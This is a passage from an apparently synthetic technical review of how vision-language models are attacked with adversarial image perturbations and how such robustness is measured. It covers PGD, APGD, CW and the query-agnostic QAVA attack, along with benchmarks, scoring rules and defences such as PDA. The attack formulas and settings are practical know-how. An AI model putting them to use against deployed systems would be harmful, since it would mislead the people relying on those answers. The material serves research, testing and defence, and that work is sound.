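# Measuring how vision-language models withstand attacks on counting, text reading, spatial and hallucination tasks

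## How images are attacked and answers are scored

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input, so it can answer questions about a photograph. These models make mistakes on unaltered images, and they make many more when someone deliberately alters the image, sometimes too faintly for a person to notice. Researchers first studied this effect in image classifiers, which are networks that sort images into fixed categories. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulated it as an optimisation problem. Vision-language models have the same weakness because they process images with similar networks.

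To measure how well a model withstands attacks, researchers ask it the same questions twice, once with the original images and once with the attacked ones. The share of correct answers is called clean accuracy in the first round and attacked accuracy in the second. The gap between the two depends on how the attacker changed the image, the type of question and what the scorer accepts as a right answer. Conventions differ on all three. Jiang, Wang and colleagues found no consensus even on what adversarial robustness means for these models (*Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025).

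### From image to answer

Most vision-language models have three parts (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A connecting layer converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then uses the converted vectors and the question to write the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately, align them using images with captions, and then train on examples of instructions about images.

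Models differ most in the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues, 2023) compares three models that show this range. LLaVA uses CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and a simple projection layer that maps CLIP's image vectors into the same space as the word vectors. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a related encoder, EVA-CLIP, followed by a Q-former, a small network whose learned query vectors extract information from the encoder's output for the language model.

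Suppose a photograph of a bakery shows three bicycles, a sign with the opening hours, a bench to the left of the door, and no dog. A model is asked how many bicycles there are, what the sign says, what is to the left of the door, and whether there is a dog. LLaVA's image encoder produces the same vectors whichever question follows, so one altered image can disturb all four answers. But the questions depend on different information. Reading the sign requires fine detail, since a single wrong character makes the answer wrong. Counting requires the model to keep similar objects separate, and the question about the bench requires the positions of the bench and the door. A coarse impression of the image may be enough to answer the question about the dog, and a model that guesses will often be right.

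### Changing the image

An attacker needs a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, use the loss on which developers train the model in the first place:

L(x, p, y) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens of y, x, p)

Here x is the image, p the question and y the correct answer, and the sum runs over the tokens of that answer. If the model gives the one-token answer "three" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the probability falls to 0.1, the loss rises to about 2.30. In an untargeted attack the attacker looks for a change δ to the image that solves

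maximise L(x + δ, p, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the output in advance, such as "seventeen", and minimises the loss on that text under the same bound on changes to the image. Targeted attacks need more iterations. Malik and colleagues ran 100 for their basic untargeted attack and 10,000 for the targeted one.

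The bound ε is the perturbation budget. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three values between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so they write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, and all of them can change at once. An image of 336 by 336 pixels, the input size of the CLIP encoder that Malik and colleagues tested, has 338,688 values. Cui and colleagues describe changes at 8/255 as almost imperceptible. Their "strong" setting of 0.2, or 51/255, leaves clearly visible noise.

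The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues give its step, here in the notation of questions and answers, as

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, p, y)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and the sign function keeps only that direction, plus or minus. The attacker moves every value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. With the normal settings of Cui and colleagues (20 steps, α = 2/255, ε = 8/255), a red value that starts at 120 and has a plus sign at each step goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. The sign can flip in a later step because the other pixels have also changed, and the value then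 drops to 126. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε.

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and a poor choice makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed APGD, which sets the step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks progress at fixed points, the first three after 22, 41 and 57 of 100 iterations. APGD halves the step and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not changed at the last check and the best loss has not improved since.

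Across 43 classifiers trained to resist attack, APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, only slightly below the 54.84% left by the version of PGD that most often did best. The serious errors were in the results for individual models. When a classifier is almost certain of the right class, the gradient can round to exactly zero, and PGD stops moving even though a damaging change exists. With a combination of four attacks, Croce and Hein cut the reported accuracy of 13 models by more than 10%. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound, since a better search within the same budget may find damaging changes that the first one missed.

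The part of the model the attacker uses to compute the gradient also matters. Malik and colleagues compute it from the answer back through the language model and the connecting layer to the pixels, so their attack works against one particular answer. Cui and colleagues use only the vision encoder, which takes far less computation, and push the image away from a short description of its content. This kind of attack may not affect the content the question is about. Both count as white-box attacks.

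### Attacks, damage and hard questions

Published results use "robustness" for tests of quite different kinds.

| Test | What changes | What the maker relies on | In the bakery photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | Pixel values, within a budget | Weights and gradients of the tested model | Faint noise, computed to make "three" unlikely |
| Transfer attack | Pixel values, within a budget | Weights and gradients of another model | The same noise, shown to a model with secret weights |
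| Typographic attack | Words placed in the image | The model's tendency to trust text | A card reading "pharmacy" on the door |
| Corruption | Blur, noise, resampling | No model at all | A shaky, badly compressed copy |
| Hard question set | The questions only | Knowledge of where models go wrong | "Is there a car?" about a street without one |

Transfer attacks matter because companies keep the weights of many commercial models private. Attackers compute the image on a surrogate model, then use it on the target. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which images made with CLIP and BLIP also misled MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2. Attacks are usually weaker after transfer. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the best classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attack. A good score against transferred images may therefore mean only that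 the attack transferred poorly.

Corruptions can change an image about as much as attacks do, but they are not optimised to make the model fail. When Malik and colleagues added random noise to clean images, LLaVA's scores stayed largely intact, while optimised changes of at most 8/255 brought them close to zero. Random noise pushes the vectors in no particular direction, whereas an attacker picks the most damaging direction available.

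### The recurring test sets

POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation of Li and colleagues, is the clearest case of a hard question set that readers mistake for an attack. It tests for object hallucination, a model's claim that an object is in the image when it is not. The questions all take the form "Is there a chair in the image?". Li and colleagues drew 500 photographs from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. POPE's three splits all use unaltered images and differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random split takes any absent object, the popular split takes those most frequent in the whole collection, and the adversarial split takes those that most often occur with objects in the picture, such as a fork where there is a plate.

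InstructBLIP's accuracy still fell, from 88.73% on the random split to 81.37% on the popular one and 74.37% on the adversarial one. It recognised 93 to 94% of present objects on all three splits, but the published figures imply that its correct "no" answers for absent objects fell from about 84% on the random split to 55% on the adversarial one. The 14-point drop in accuracy between those two splits therefore reflects how readily the model expects objects that usually appear together, such as forks and plates, rather than damage from an attack. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses the benchmark, with the same three-and-three design.

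VQAv2 covers general questions about COCO photographs, including counting questions. It was designed to weaken the language prior, which is what a model can answer from the question's wording alone. In the first version of the set, "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions that began with "How many", and always answering "yes" to questions that began with "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, therefore showed workers each question with 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one that would change the answer. The workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. The added photographs only partly weakened the prior, as a model that received only the question scored 48.21% on the old set and 43.01% on the new one.

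Most studies test reading with TextVQA, introduced in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019). It has 45,336 questions about 28,408 photographs of things like billboards, traffic signs and whiteboards, and every question requires reading the text in the picture. Answers average 1.7 words, and many are names or numbers that a model cannot easily guess.

Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, collected over 31,000 spoken questions that blind people had asked about pictures they took with their phones. Many of the pictures are blurred or badly framed, which complicates a robustness test because the "clean" images already contain these flaws. Many of the questions are also unanswerable (58%, according to Singh and colleagues), so a model that responds to a ruined image by calling the question unanswerable may gain points.

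ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice questions from school science, many with a picture and a passage of background text. Cui and colleagues observe that the text is often enough to answer the question, which limits the effect of any attack on the picture. MME is a broad benchmark that covers both perception and cognition, according to *Logical Closed Loop* (2024). *Generate, but Verify* (2025) reports that MME's hallucination subset asks about existence, number, position and colour, mostly in yes/no form. This makes the subset especially useful for comparing tasks, since four abilities rarely share one answer format.

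### Scoring an answer

For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, but not every paper uses it as the main measure. For POPE, Li and colleagues chose the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). One early model, MultiModal-GPT, said "yes" to almost every question, which gave it 50% accuracy, the chance level, and an F1 score of 66.67. Because a model that takes nothing from the image can have an F1 score in the high sixties, F1 scores aren't comparable with another paper's accuracy.

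Free answers need a more lenient rule, because people word things differently. *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey, gives the case of a model that answers "dog" where the key has "dogs" and gets no credit. The remedy goes back to Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, who asked ten people to answer each question and scored a model's answer as

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1).

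Before matching, the scorer puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits and strips punctuation and articles. If seven people counted 3 bicycles, two counted 4 and one wrote "many", a model that answers "three" gets full marks, while "4" gets 0.67 and "many" gets 0.33. VQAv2, TextVQA and VizWiz all supply ten human answers per question for this scoring.

Under this rule, even the best possible answer may fall short of full marks when people disagree, as *Visual Question Answering* (2023) points out; with ten different answers, the maximum is 0.33. When people split between "yes" and "no", both answers can earn full marks. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that answering "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71% under this rule, compared with an expected score of about 50%. The chance level therefore depends on both the scoring rule and the question format.

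CIDEr scores a model's description of a whole image by the word sequences it shares with human captions, giving more weight to sequences that are rare across the caption collection. COCO has five human captions for each image, according to *Towards Models that Can See and Read* (2023). CIDEr is not a percentage and can exceed 100, as it did when LLaVA with its standard encoder reached 121.30 on clean COCO images in the tests of Malik and colleagues. A loss of 20 CIDEr points is therefore not directly comparable to a loss of 20 points of accuracy. MME totals are not percentages either, and Cui and colleagues list a clean score of 1,536 for LLaVA.

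### Measuring the loss

One result from Cui and colleagues illustrates three of the four common measures. On POPE, InstructBLIP had a clean accuracy of 82.83% and an attacked accuracy of 52.00% under APGD at the strong setting.

The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy, or 82.83 − 52.00 = 30.83 percentage points. The relative drop is the absolute drop divided by clean accuracy, or 30.83 / 82.83 ≈ 37%. By that measure, the model seems to have kept almost two thirds of its ability.

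Chance-corrected retention first takes away what guessing would earn:

(attacked accuracy − chance level) / (clean accuracy − chance level)

With a chance level of 50%, this comes to (52.00 − 50) / (82.83 − 50) = 2.00 / 32.83, or 6%. By this measure, the attack removed nearly all the accuracy the model had gained from seeing the image. The value is negative if accuracy falls below chance, which can happen when the attacker knows the right answer and steers the model away from it. The chance level depends on the task. It is 25% for four equally likely options and close to zero for reading the text on a sign, but it can be far above zero for open questions like those in VQAv2, where a model can use language priors to guess answers from the wording of the question.

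The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. A targeted attack succeeds when the model produces the attacker's text. Malik and colleagues used 25 images with three target captions each, so 60 successes out of 75 attacks would give a rate of 80%. For untargeted attacks, the rate is usually calculated only over questions the model answered correctly before the attack. This matches the definition of Croce and Hein, under which an image counts as adversarial only if the model was right about the original. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the attack makes 200 of those answers wrong, the success rate is 25%. If 20 wrong answers also become right, accuracy under attack is 62%, a relative drop of only 22.5% from the original 80%. The success rate and the relative drop are equal only when no wrong answer becomes right, but wrong answers often do become right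 on yes/no questions.

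## The same attack on six question sets: Cui and colleagues, 2023

In December 2023 Cui and colleagues tested how one kind of image attack affects six sets of questions. They used LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which newer systems have since overtaken, so the scores don't show how well current models withstand attacks. Their design of attacking only the vision encoder is still in use. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses it to save computation.

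The main result was a wide gap between tasks. LLaVA lost nearly two thirds of its score when describing the attacked photographs, but less than a quarter when answering questions about them. Cui and colleagues concluded that the models are fairly robust at question answering. The gap could have other causes, and some of their figures help distinguish between them.

### Making the attacked images

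For VQAv2, the attack starts from the label of the main object in each photograph, such as "sheep". CLIP comes with a text encoder, which turns "a photo of a sheep" into a vector and does the same for every other label on the list. Each label k then gets a score, which is the similarity between its vector and the image's vector:

sₖ = cos(E(x + δ), T(tₖ))

L = −log( exp(s_y) / Σₖ exp(sₖ) )

E is the vision encoder, T is the text encoder, tₖ is the phrase for label k, and y is the correct label. PGD and APGD change the image to raise L, which pushes the encoder towards a wrong label. The formula does not include the question or its answer.

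The other question sets lack such labels, so Cui and colleagues had LLaVA describe each clean image in one sentence and then altered the image to weaken its match with that sentence. The attacks on the six sets are therefore similar but not identical. Within a set, the model receives the same altered version of an image for every question about it.

They used a third attack, CW (after Carlini and Wagner), which searches for a small total change to the image that puts a wrong label ahead of the right one. It has no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. A constant c sets the weight given to success relative to keeping the change small.

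Caption retrieval on COCO served as the contrast. The attack pushed the image away from the average of its five human captions, and the model then wrote a short description. The model got a point if the human caption closest to its description, out of the whole collection, belonged to the right photograph. This test is hard even on clean images, because a correct but general description may be closer to the caption of a similar photograph.

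### How much each task lost

The table gives LLaVA's results under PGD at 8/255. The last column shows the vision encoder's own accuracy loss, as a share of its clean accuracy, when matching attacked images to the right label or caption.

| Question set | Clean | Attacked | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Encoder's relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO caption retrieval | 36.58 | 13.10 | 23.48 | 64.2% | 81.4% |
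| MME (total score) | 1,536 | 1,187 | 349 | 22.7% | 81.4% |
| VQAv2 | 78.43 | 64.38 | 14.05 | 17.9% | 65.3% |
| TextVQA | 62.14 | 51.44 | 10.70 | 17.2% | 85.1% |
| POPE | 85.55 | 73.13 | 12.42 | 14.5% | 91.0% |
| ScienceQA | 71.59 | 68.77 | 2.82 | 3.9% | 76.5% |

Damage to the encoder poorly predicts damage to the answers. On POPE, the encoder lost 91% of its accuracy and LLaVA lost only 14.5%. However, guessing would score 50%, and LLaVA lost about a third of its accuracy above that level.

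BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP also lost the most in caption retrieval (about 95% each) and the least on ScienceQA (7% and 10%). The order of the other question sets varied between models. LLaVA lost slightly more on TextVQA than on POPE, while BLIP-2 lost less on TextVQA (14.8%) than on POPE (18.7%). These results don't show whether reading text is easier or harder to disturb than recognising objects. At the strong setting of 51/255, LLaVA lost 31 to 35% on each of VQAv2, TextVQA and POPE.

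The percentages here are calculated from the raw scores, because some of the paper's printed percentages do not match them. For InstructBLIP on MME, Cui and colleagues report a 30% fall, but their scores of 1,248 and 704 give a 44% fall. The error may instead be in the 704, because InstructBLIP scored almost the same, 703, under a much stronger version of the attack, and a 30% fall would have left about 874. The published conference version has the same discrepancy, so neither figure is safe to use. Cui and colleagues also write that the encoder's accuracy on ScienceQA is below 1% after the normal attacks, but their results table lists 10.08% for CLIP under PGD.

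### Questions about something else in the picture

Cui and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. One is that many questions concern parts of the image the attack did not target. Their opening example is a photograph of two sheep on a ledge, altered to move it away from "a photo of a sheep". LLaVA described it as people sitting in a tub, one holding a toothbrush, and when asked which animal was in the image, it answered "None". But it still correctly identified the scene as outdoors, with trees in the background.

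They then grouped the VQAv2 questions by their opening words and compared how much accuracy LLaVA lost on each group under APGD at 8/255. Accuracy fell most on questions such as "what animal", "what room" and "what color", and least on those that begin with "is", "has" or "can". PGD produced a similar pattern in all three models. Cui and colleagues argue that "what" questions usually ask about the main object or its properties, while "is" and "can" questions tend to be about the surroundings.

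But the two groups also take different kinds of answers. Questions that begin with "is", "has" or "can" mostly take a yes or a no, so a model that can no longer interpret the image will still be right about half the time, whereas a guess at "what animal" will usually be wrong. The figure would therefore look much the same if the attack had damaged every part of the image equally. "What room" also fits the explanation poorly, since a room is not the main object of a photograph. Separating the two causes would require comparing yes/no questions about the main object with yes/no questions about the background.

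A cleaner comparison comes from a test in which Cui and colleagues asked the models to name the main object in COCO photographs. They made the attacked images in the same way as for VQAv2. The images were very probably the same ones, because the encoder's accuracy is identical in both tests, at 89.21% before PGD and 31.00% after. LLaVA's accuracy at naming the object fell from 87.51% to 48.25%, a relative drop of 45%, compared with 18% on the VQAv2 questions. An attack on an image's label thus does far more harm when the question asks for that label. For finer labels, such as dishes in Food-101 or car models in Stanford Cars, LLaVA's relative drop was 84%.

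Counting questions are often about the attacked object too. LLaVA and InstructBLIP both answered 0 when asked how many giraffes were in a strongly attacked photograph of two. BLIP-2 still answered "two", although it identified the animals as an octopus. Its answer may have been a guess, since "2" is a likely answer to "how many" questions even without the image.

The scoring does not capture some of the damage. When asked whether a giraffe was a baby, LLaVA said "yes" before the attack and "no" after it, and both count as correct. Its count of the statues on a building changed from 5 to 4, also without losing credit. These are single examples, but the VQA scoring rule can credit different answers to any question where the human answers differ.

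### Answers that come from the text

The other explanation is that the wording of the question sometimes supplies the answer. Asked why a cow in an attacked photograph was lying down, LLaVA answered "Resting", which it could have guessed from the question alone. ScienceQA is the extreme case, and a high score there under attack may reflect a language prior rather than robustness. The simplest check is to run the questions without the image. If LLaVA scored about 69% that way, the attack would have destroyed nearly everything the image contributed. Cui and colleagues did not report this score.

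Instead, they tested the effect of text by returning to the task of naming the main object and adding a one-sentence description of the correct object to the prompt. LLaVA had written these descriptions in advance, one for each class. The one for sheep begins "Sheep have a head with two large, curved horns", so it gives away the answer. The table shows accuracy under APGD.

| Model and prompt | Clean | 8/255 | 51/255 |
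|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, question only | 87.51 | 52.06 | 8.11 |
| LLaVA, with description | 93.74 | 72.61 | 37.65 |
| BLIP-2, question only | 86.47 | 31.39 | 2.37 |
| BLIP-2, with description | 97.67 | 87.29 | 98.43 |
| InstructBLIP, question only | 89.89 | 22.35 | 2.18 |
| InstructBLIP, with description | 88.94 | 68.74 | 89.22 |

All three models scored higher with the description. However, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP scored higher under the stronger attack than under the weaker one, and BLIP-2 even beat its score on clean images. Cui and colleagues suspect that the strong attack left so little usable information in the images that both models ignored them and repeated the object named in the prompt. LLaVA's score kept falling as the attack got stronger, perhaps because it receives image and text as separate tokens. The Q-former in the other two models may let the text outweigh the image.

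The experiment therefore confirms that text in the prompt can raise a model's score on attacked images, but it gives little reason to call this robustness, because a model that copies its prompt would copy a false description just as readily. Cui and colleagues did not test attacked images paired with descriptions of the wrong object. Such a test would have shown how much of the improvement came from copying.

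### Mismatch instead of robustness

Neither explanation settles whether the models resist attacks on question answering or had never been attacked there. If the attack wasn't aimed at the question, a small drop in performance reflects that mismatch and is weak evidence of how robust the model is. Cui and colleagues come close to this reading when they put "robust" in quotation marks in their conclusion.

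Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, aimed an attack directly at the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a smaller version of the same model. The attack computes gradients through the whole model, using both the question and the accepted answers. It runs APGD against several of those answers in turn, stops attacking an image once its score is low enough, and finishes with targeted attacks on the remaining images. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 74.5% to 2.9% at a budget of 2/255 and to 0.0% at 4/255. On TextVQA it fell from 37.1% to 0.5% and then 0.0%. Descriptions of COCO images suffered about as much, with CIDEr dropping from 115.5 to 4.0 at 2/255. At that budget, a quarter of what Cui and colleagues used, question answering was no longer more robust than description.

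This is strong evidence for the mismatch reading, but besides choosing a different target, Schlarmann and colleagues searched for longer and combined several attacks. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *VEAttack*, using a white-box attack on one task to make images and then testing them on the other. At 4/255, images made to spoil LLaVA's descriptions did little harm to its answers on VQAv2, and vice versa, so even an attack through the full model is weak on a task it was not aimed at.

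Mei and colleagues identified a second mismatch, inside the encoder. CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole image, called the class token, and a separate vector for each small patch. CLIP compares images with text using the class token, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors. An attack on the match between image and label, like that of Cui and colleagues, therefore targets the class token, which LLaVA never receives, and disturbs the patch vectors only indirectly. Mei and colleagues changed the image to turn its patch vectors as far as possible from their original directions, which requires no label, caption or question.

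Attacking the patches did much more damage than attacking the class token. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, the class-token attack left 50.0% accuracy on VQAv2 and an F1 score of 59.1 on POPE, while the patch attack left 38.4% and 42.8. On the 13B version that Cui and colleagues had tested, the patch attack used half their perturbation budget and cut VQAv2 accuracy from 75.6% to 37.6% and TextVQA accuracy from 39.0% to 8.6%. These are relative losses of 50% and 78%, whereas Cui and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two question sets. This contrast should be treated with caution because the clean TextVQA scores of the two studies are far apart (39.0% here and 62.14% in Cui and colleagues), so the prompts or the scoring must have differed.

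The class token probably also explains the odd results of CW. In its strong form, CW reduced the encoder's accuracy on the VQAv2 labels to 0.04%, but LLaVA still answered 75.16% of the questions correctly, only three points below its clean score. Cui and colleagues had set CW's confidence parameter to zero, so once a wrong label was narrowly ahead, the search gained nothing by widening the lead. A narrow lead is enough to make the encoder choose the wrong label, but the patch vectors may have hardly changed.

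The original scores are still useful for estimating the harm from an attacker who knows what the picture shows but not what someone will ask about it. This situation is realistic, and later researchers built better attacks for it. But the scores are a poor basis for ranking tasks by how well models withstand attack.

### From query decomposition to PDA

Cui and colleagues turned their findings into a defence for image classification, which they called query decomposition. In practice nobody can add a description of the right object, because finding that object is the task. They therefore listed 20 candidates for each image, always including the right one, and asked LLaVA separately whether each was present. Each question included a description of its own candidate, so the descriptions no longer revealed the answer. They took the candidate with the highest confidence as the prediction.

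On COCO under PGD at 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy was 65.30% with query decomposition and 48.25% without it. At 51/255, the figures were 35.88% and 22.58%. Some of this gain would appear even without an attack, because choosing among 20 candidates is easier than naming an object that the scorer matches against the full list of labels. On ImageNet, which has a much longer list, clean accuracy rose from 28.10% to 90.62%. A fair comparison would have given the undefended model the same 20 options. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which questions like those in VQAv2 do not have.

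*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026), short for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation, extended the idea to open questions. A text-only language model, GPT-4.1-mini in the main tests, first rewrites the question in five ways. It then splits each version into three simple questions, each about a single visual fact, such as whether an object is present, how many there are or where one is relative to another. The vision-language model answers all 15 questions. The text model combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote over the five results selects the final answer. The text model does not receive the image, so the attack cannot influence how it rewrites the question.

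PDA changes the question so that it no longer matches the one the attacker expected. The obvious counter is to attack many rewritten versions at once. Xu and colleagues tried this by averaging the loss over sampled paraphrases, sampled decompositions, or both. The accuracies below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQAv2.

| Attack | No defence | With PDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 87.1% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 44.5% | 75.4% |
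| PGD, 8/255 | 39% | 72% |
| Averaged over paraphrases | 41% | 72% |
| Averaged over decompositions | 40% | 70% |
| Averaged over both | 42% | 74% |

PDA regained roughly three quarters of the accuracy lost to PGD at 2/255, without any retraining. This result means less if the attacks were weak, and there are several signs that they were. Schlarmann and colleagues reduced the same undefended model to 2.9% on VQAv2 at 2/255, whereas here it kept 44.5% at 2/255 and 39% at 8/255. The averaged attacks were aimed at PDA, yet they hurt the undefended model more than plain PGD did, which should not happen if PGD had come close to the most damaging change possible. Averaging over both sources of variation also did less damage to PDA than averaging over either one alone, although an attack that accounts for more of the defence should do at least as well.

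Simple image processing helped nearly as much as PDA. Compressing the attacked image as a JPEG brought accuracy on VQAv2 back to 68%, and randomly altering the image brought it to 70%. Combining random alterations with PDA brought it to 80%. Perturbations are often this fragile when the attacker has not accounted for image processing. PDA's scores are best read as upper bounds until someone runs an attack as thorough as that of Schlarmann and colleagues through the complete procedure.

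Xu and colleagues also tested commercial models on attack images made on LLaVA. On VQAv2, PDA raised GPT-5's score from 81% to 90%, a Claude model's by 6 points and a Gemini model's by 10. But the paper doesn't list these models' scores on clean images. The attack images may have lowered the scores very little, in which case the gains would come from asking more questions and voting on the answers.

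The full procedure took 15.5 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5-13B, against 4.5 without a defence. Lighter versions skip the splitting step, and the fastest needed 5.5 seconds. Results also depend on the choice of text model. Ovis2, a newer vision-language model, kept 88.0% on VQAv2 under attack with no defence. With a lighter version of PDA and Llama-3.1-8B as the text model, it dropped to 61.2%.

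## An attack made without knowing the question: QAVA, 2025

Someone who posts an altered photograph online cannot know what people will ask about it. Cui and colleagues attacked without the question by targeting the image's label or description, but many answers stayed correct. In *QAVA* (query-agnostic visual attack), Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to make models answer any question about the image wrongly. They also split their scores by type of answer (yes/no, number and other), so their results can help show whether models really withstand attacks better on some kinds of question.

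### Why attacking one known question is not enough

An attack computed for one question can leave the answers to other questions unchanged. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) shows one example in which an altered image changed one of MiniGPT-4's answers from "wood" to "metal", but the model still correctly reported ripe apples elsewhere in the picture. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) reports the same pattern for questions about documents. The success rate fell when the attacker tried to spoil several answers at once, because the attack often missed some of them.

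Untargeted attacks have more effect on answers to other questions. Zhang and colleagues computed an attack through the whole of InstructBLIP using one known question per image, then asked 50 questions about each image. Accuracy over all the questions fell from 78.00% to 57.07%. When they attacked all 50 known questions together, it fell to 42.41%. The attack using one question therefore caused nearly three fifths of the drop caused by the attack using all 50.

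### From sampled questions to one altered image

InstructBLIP's Q-former receives the question as well as the image, so its output for the same image changes with the question. QAVA handles this by averaging over a sample of questions.

The attacker first draws N questions at random from the 214,354 in the VQAv2 validation set, without regard to the image. For the bakery photograph, one of them might ask what colour the horse is. The attacker runs the clean image through the vision encoder and the Q-former once with each question and stores the output, which consists of 32 vectors of 768 numbers. The aim is then to find a change δ to the image that moves these outputs as far as possible:

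maximise L(δ) = (1/N) Σⱼ mean[ (Q(E(x + δ), tⱼ) − Q(E(x), tⱼ))² ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

E is the vision encoder, Q is the Q-former and tⱼ is the j-th sampled question. The mean runs over all the numbers in the Q-former's output. PGD raises L step by step, as in other attacks, but it has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image. On the clean image every difference is zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD would leave the image unchanged.

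The formula contains no correct answer, and the attack never runs the language model. Zhang and colleagues needed 6.3 GB of graphics memory and 387 seconds for QAVA with ten questions, compared with 32.6 GB and 7,788 seconds for the attack on all 50 known questions.

For its main test, QAVA used 32 VQAv2 images with 50 questions each (1,600 in total). The attack had a budget of 8/255 and ran for 20 steps of 2/255. The pool of sampled questions includes the test questions, but ten random draws will almost never include one about the image under attack. The choice of images is a bigger concern. Only about 50 of the 40,504 validation images have at least 50 questions, so the test images are few and unusual.

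### Results on VQAv2

These are the scores under PGD of InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B as its language model. "End-to-end" means the attacker computed the gradient through the language model.

| Attack | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.00 | 94.29 | 69.68 | 66.98 |
| End-to-end, 50 known questions | 42.41 | 71.13 | 50.59 | 17.56 |
| End-to-end, 25 random questions | 54.53 | 80.79 | 54.26 | 33.65 |
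| QAVA, 10 random questions | 44.85 | 73.83 | 43.25 | 22.11 |

With ten unrelated questions, QAVA did almost as much damage as the attack on all 50 real ones. Most of the improvement seems to come from attacking the Q-former's output rather than from sampling many questions. Under QAVA, the model scored 45.70 with one random question and 44.07 with 25. The number of questions mattered more for the end-to-end attack, where the score fell from 62.81 with one question to 54.53 with 25. Using questions that MiniGPT-4 wrote for each image lowered the score under QAVA only to 43.26.

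Zhang and colleagues say they cannot explain why unrelated questions work. A likely reason is that the Q-former extracts much the same information whatever the question, so an image that disturbs its output for one question disturbs it for most others. The results on captioning fit this explanation. QAVA images made with ten random questions cut InstructBLIP's CIDEr score from 160.5 to 16.9, while the end-to-end attack with ten random questions cut it to 71.4. On six of eight versions of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, but not on the other two, QAVA with ten questions did more damage than the end-to-end attack with 25.

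By raw scores, yes/no questions appear to withstand QAVA best, keeping 78% of their clean score, compared with 62% for number questions and 33% for the rest. However, the number scores are based on little data, since the published averages imply that only about 190 of the 1,600 questions are number questions. The score for number questions under QAVA varied between 42.00 and 46.60 as the number of sampled questions changed, with no clear pattern.

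### The VizWiz example

Zhang and colleagues then attacked 8,000 VizWiz photographs, each with one question from a blind person. They still drew the ten random questions from VQAv2, so the attack had to work on photographs and questions unlike those in VQAv2. They do not name the model they tested.

| Attack | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.08 | 81.74 | 28.10 | 39.14 | 10.99 |
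| End-to-end, the known question | 10.48 | 63.71 | 8.25 | 8.44 | 6.93 |
| QAVA, 10 random questions | 10.69 | 59.04 | 7.78 | 9.54 | 5.85 |

Overall, the attack worked almost as well without knowing the question as with it. The model's score on unanswerable questions also fell, so it did not gain points by calling more questions unanswerable on attacked images.

Dividing attacked scores by clean scores makes yes/no questions look far more robust than the others:

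- yes/no: 59.04 / 81.74 = 72%
- number: 7.78 / 28.10 = 28%
- other: 9.54 / 39.14 = 24%

With a chance level of 50%, however, yes/no retention is

(59.04 − 50) / (81.74 − 50) = 9.04 / 31.74 = 28%,

the same as for number questions if their chance level is zero. On this reckoning, the apparent robustness of yes/no questions comes entirely from guessing.

The same correction gives different results elsewhere. The table applies it only to yes/no questions and uses a chance level of zero for the other two categories. FlanT5-XL is another language model that Zhang and colleagues paired with InstructBLIP.

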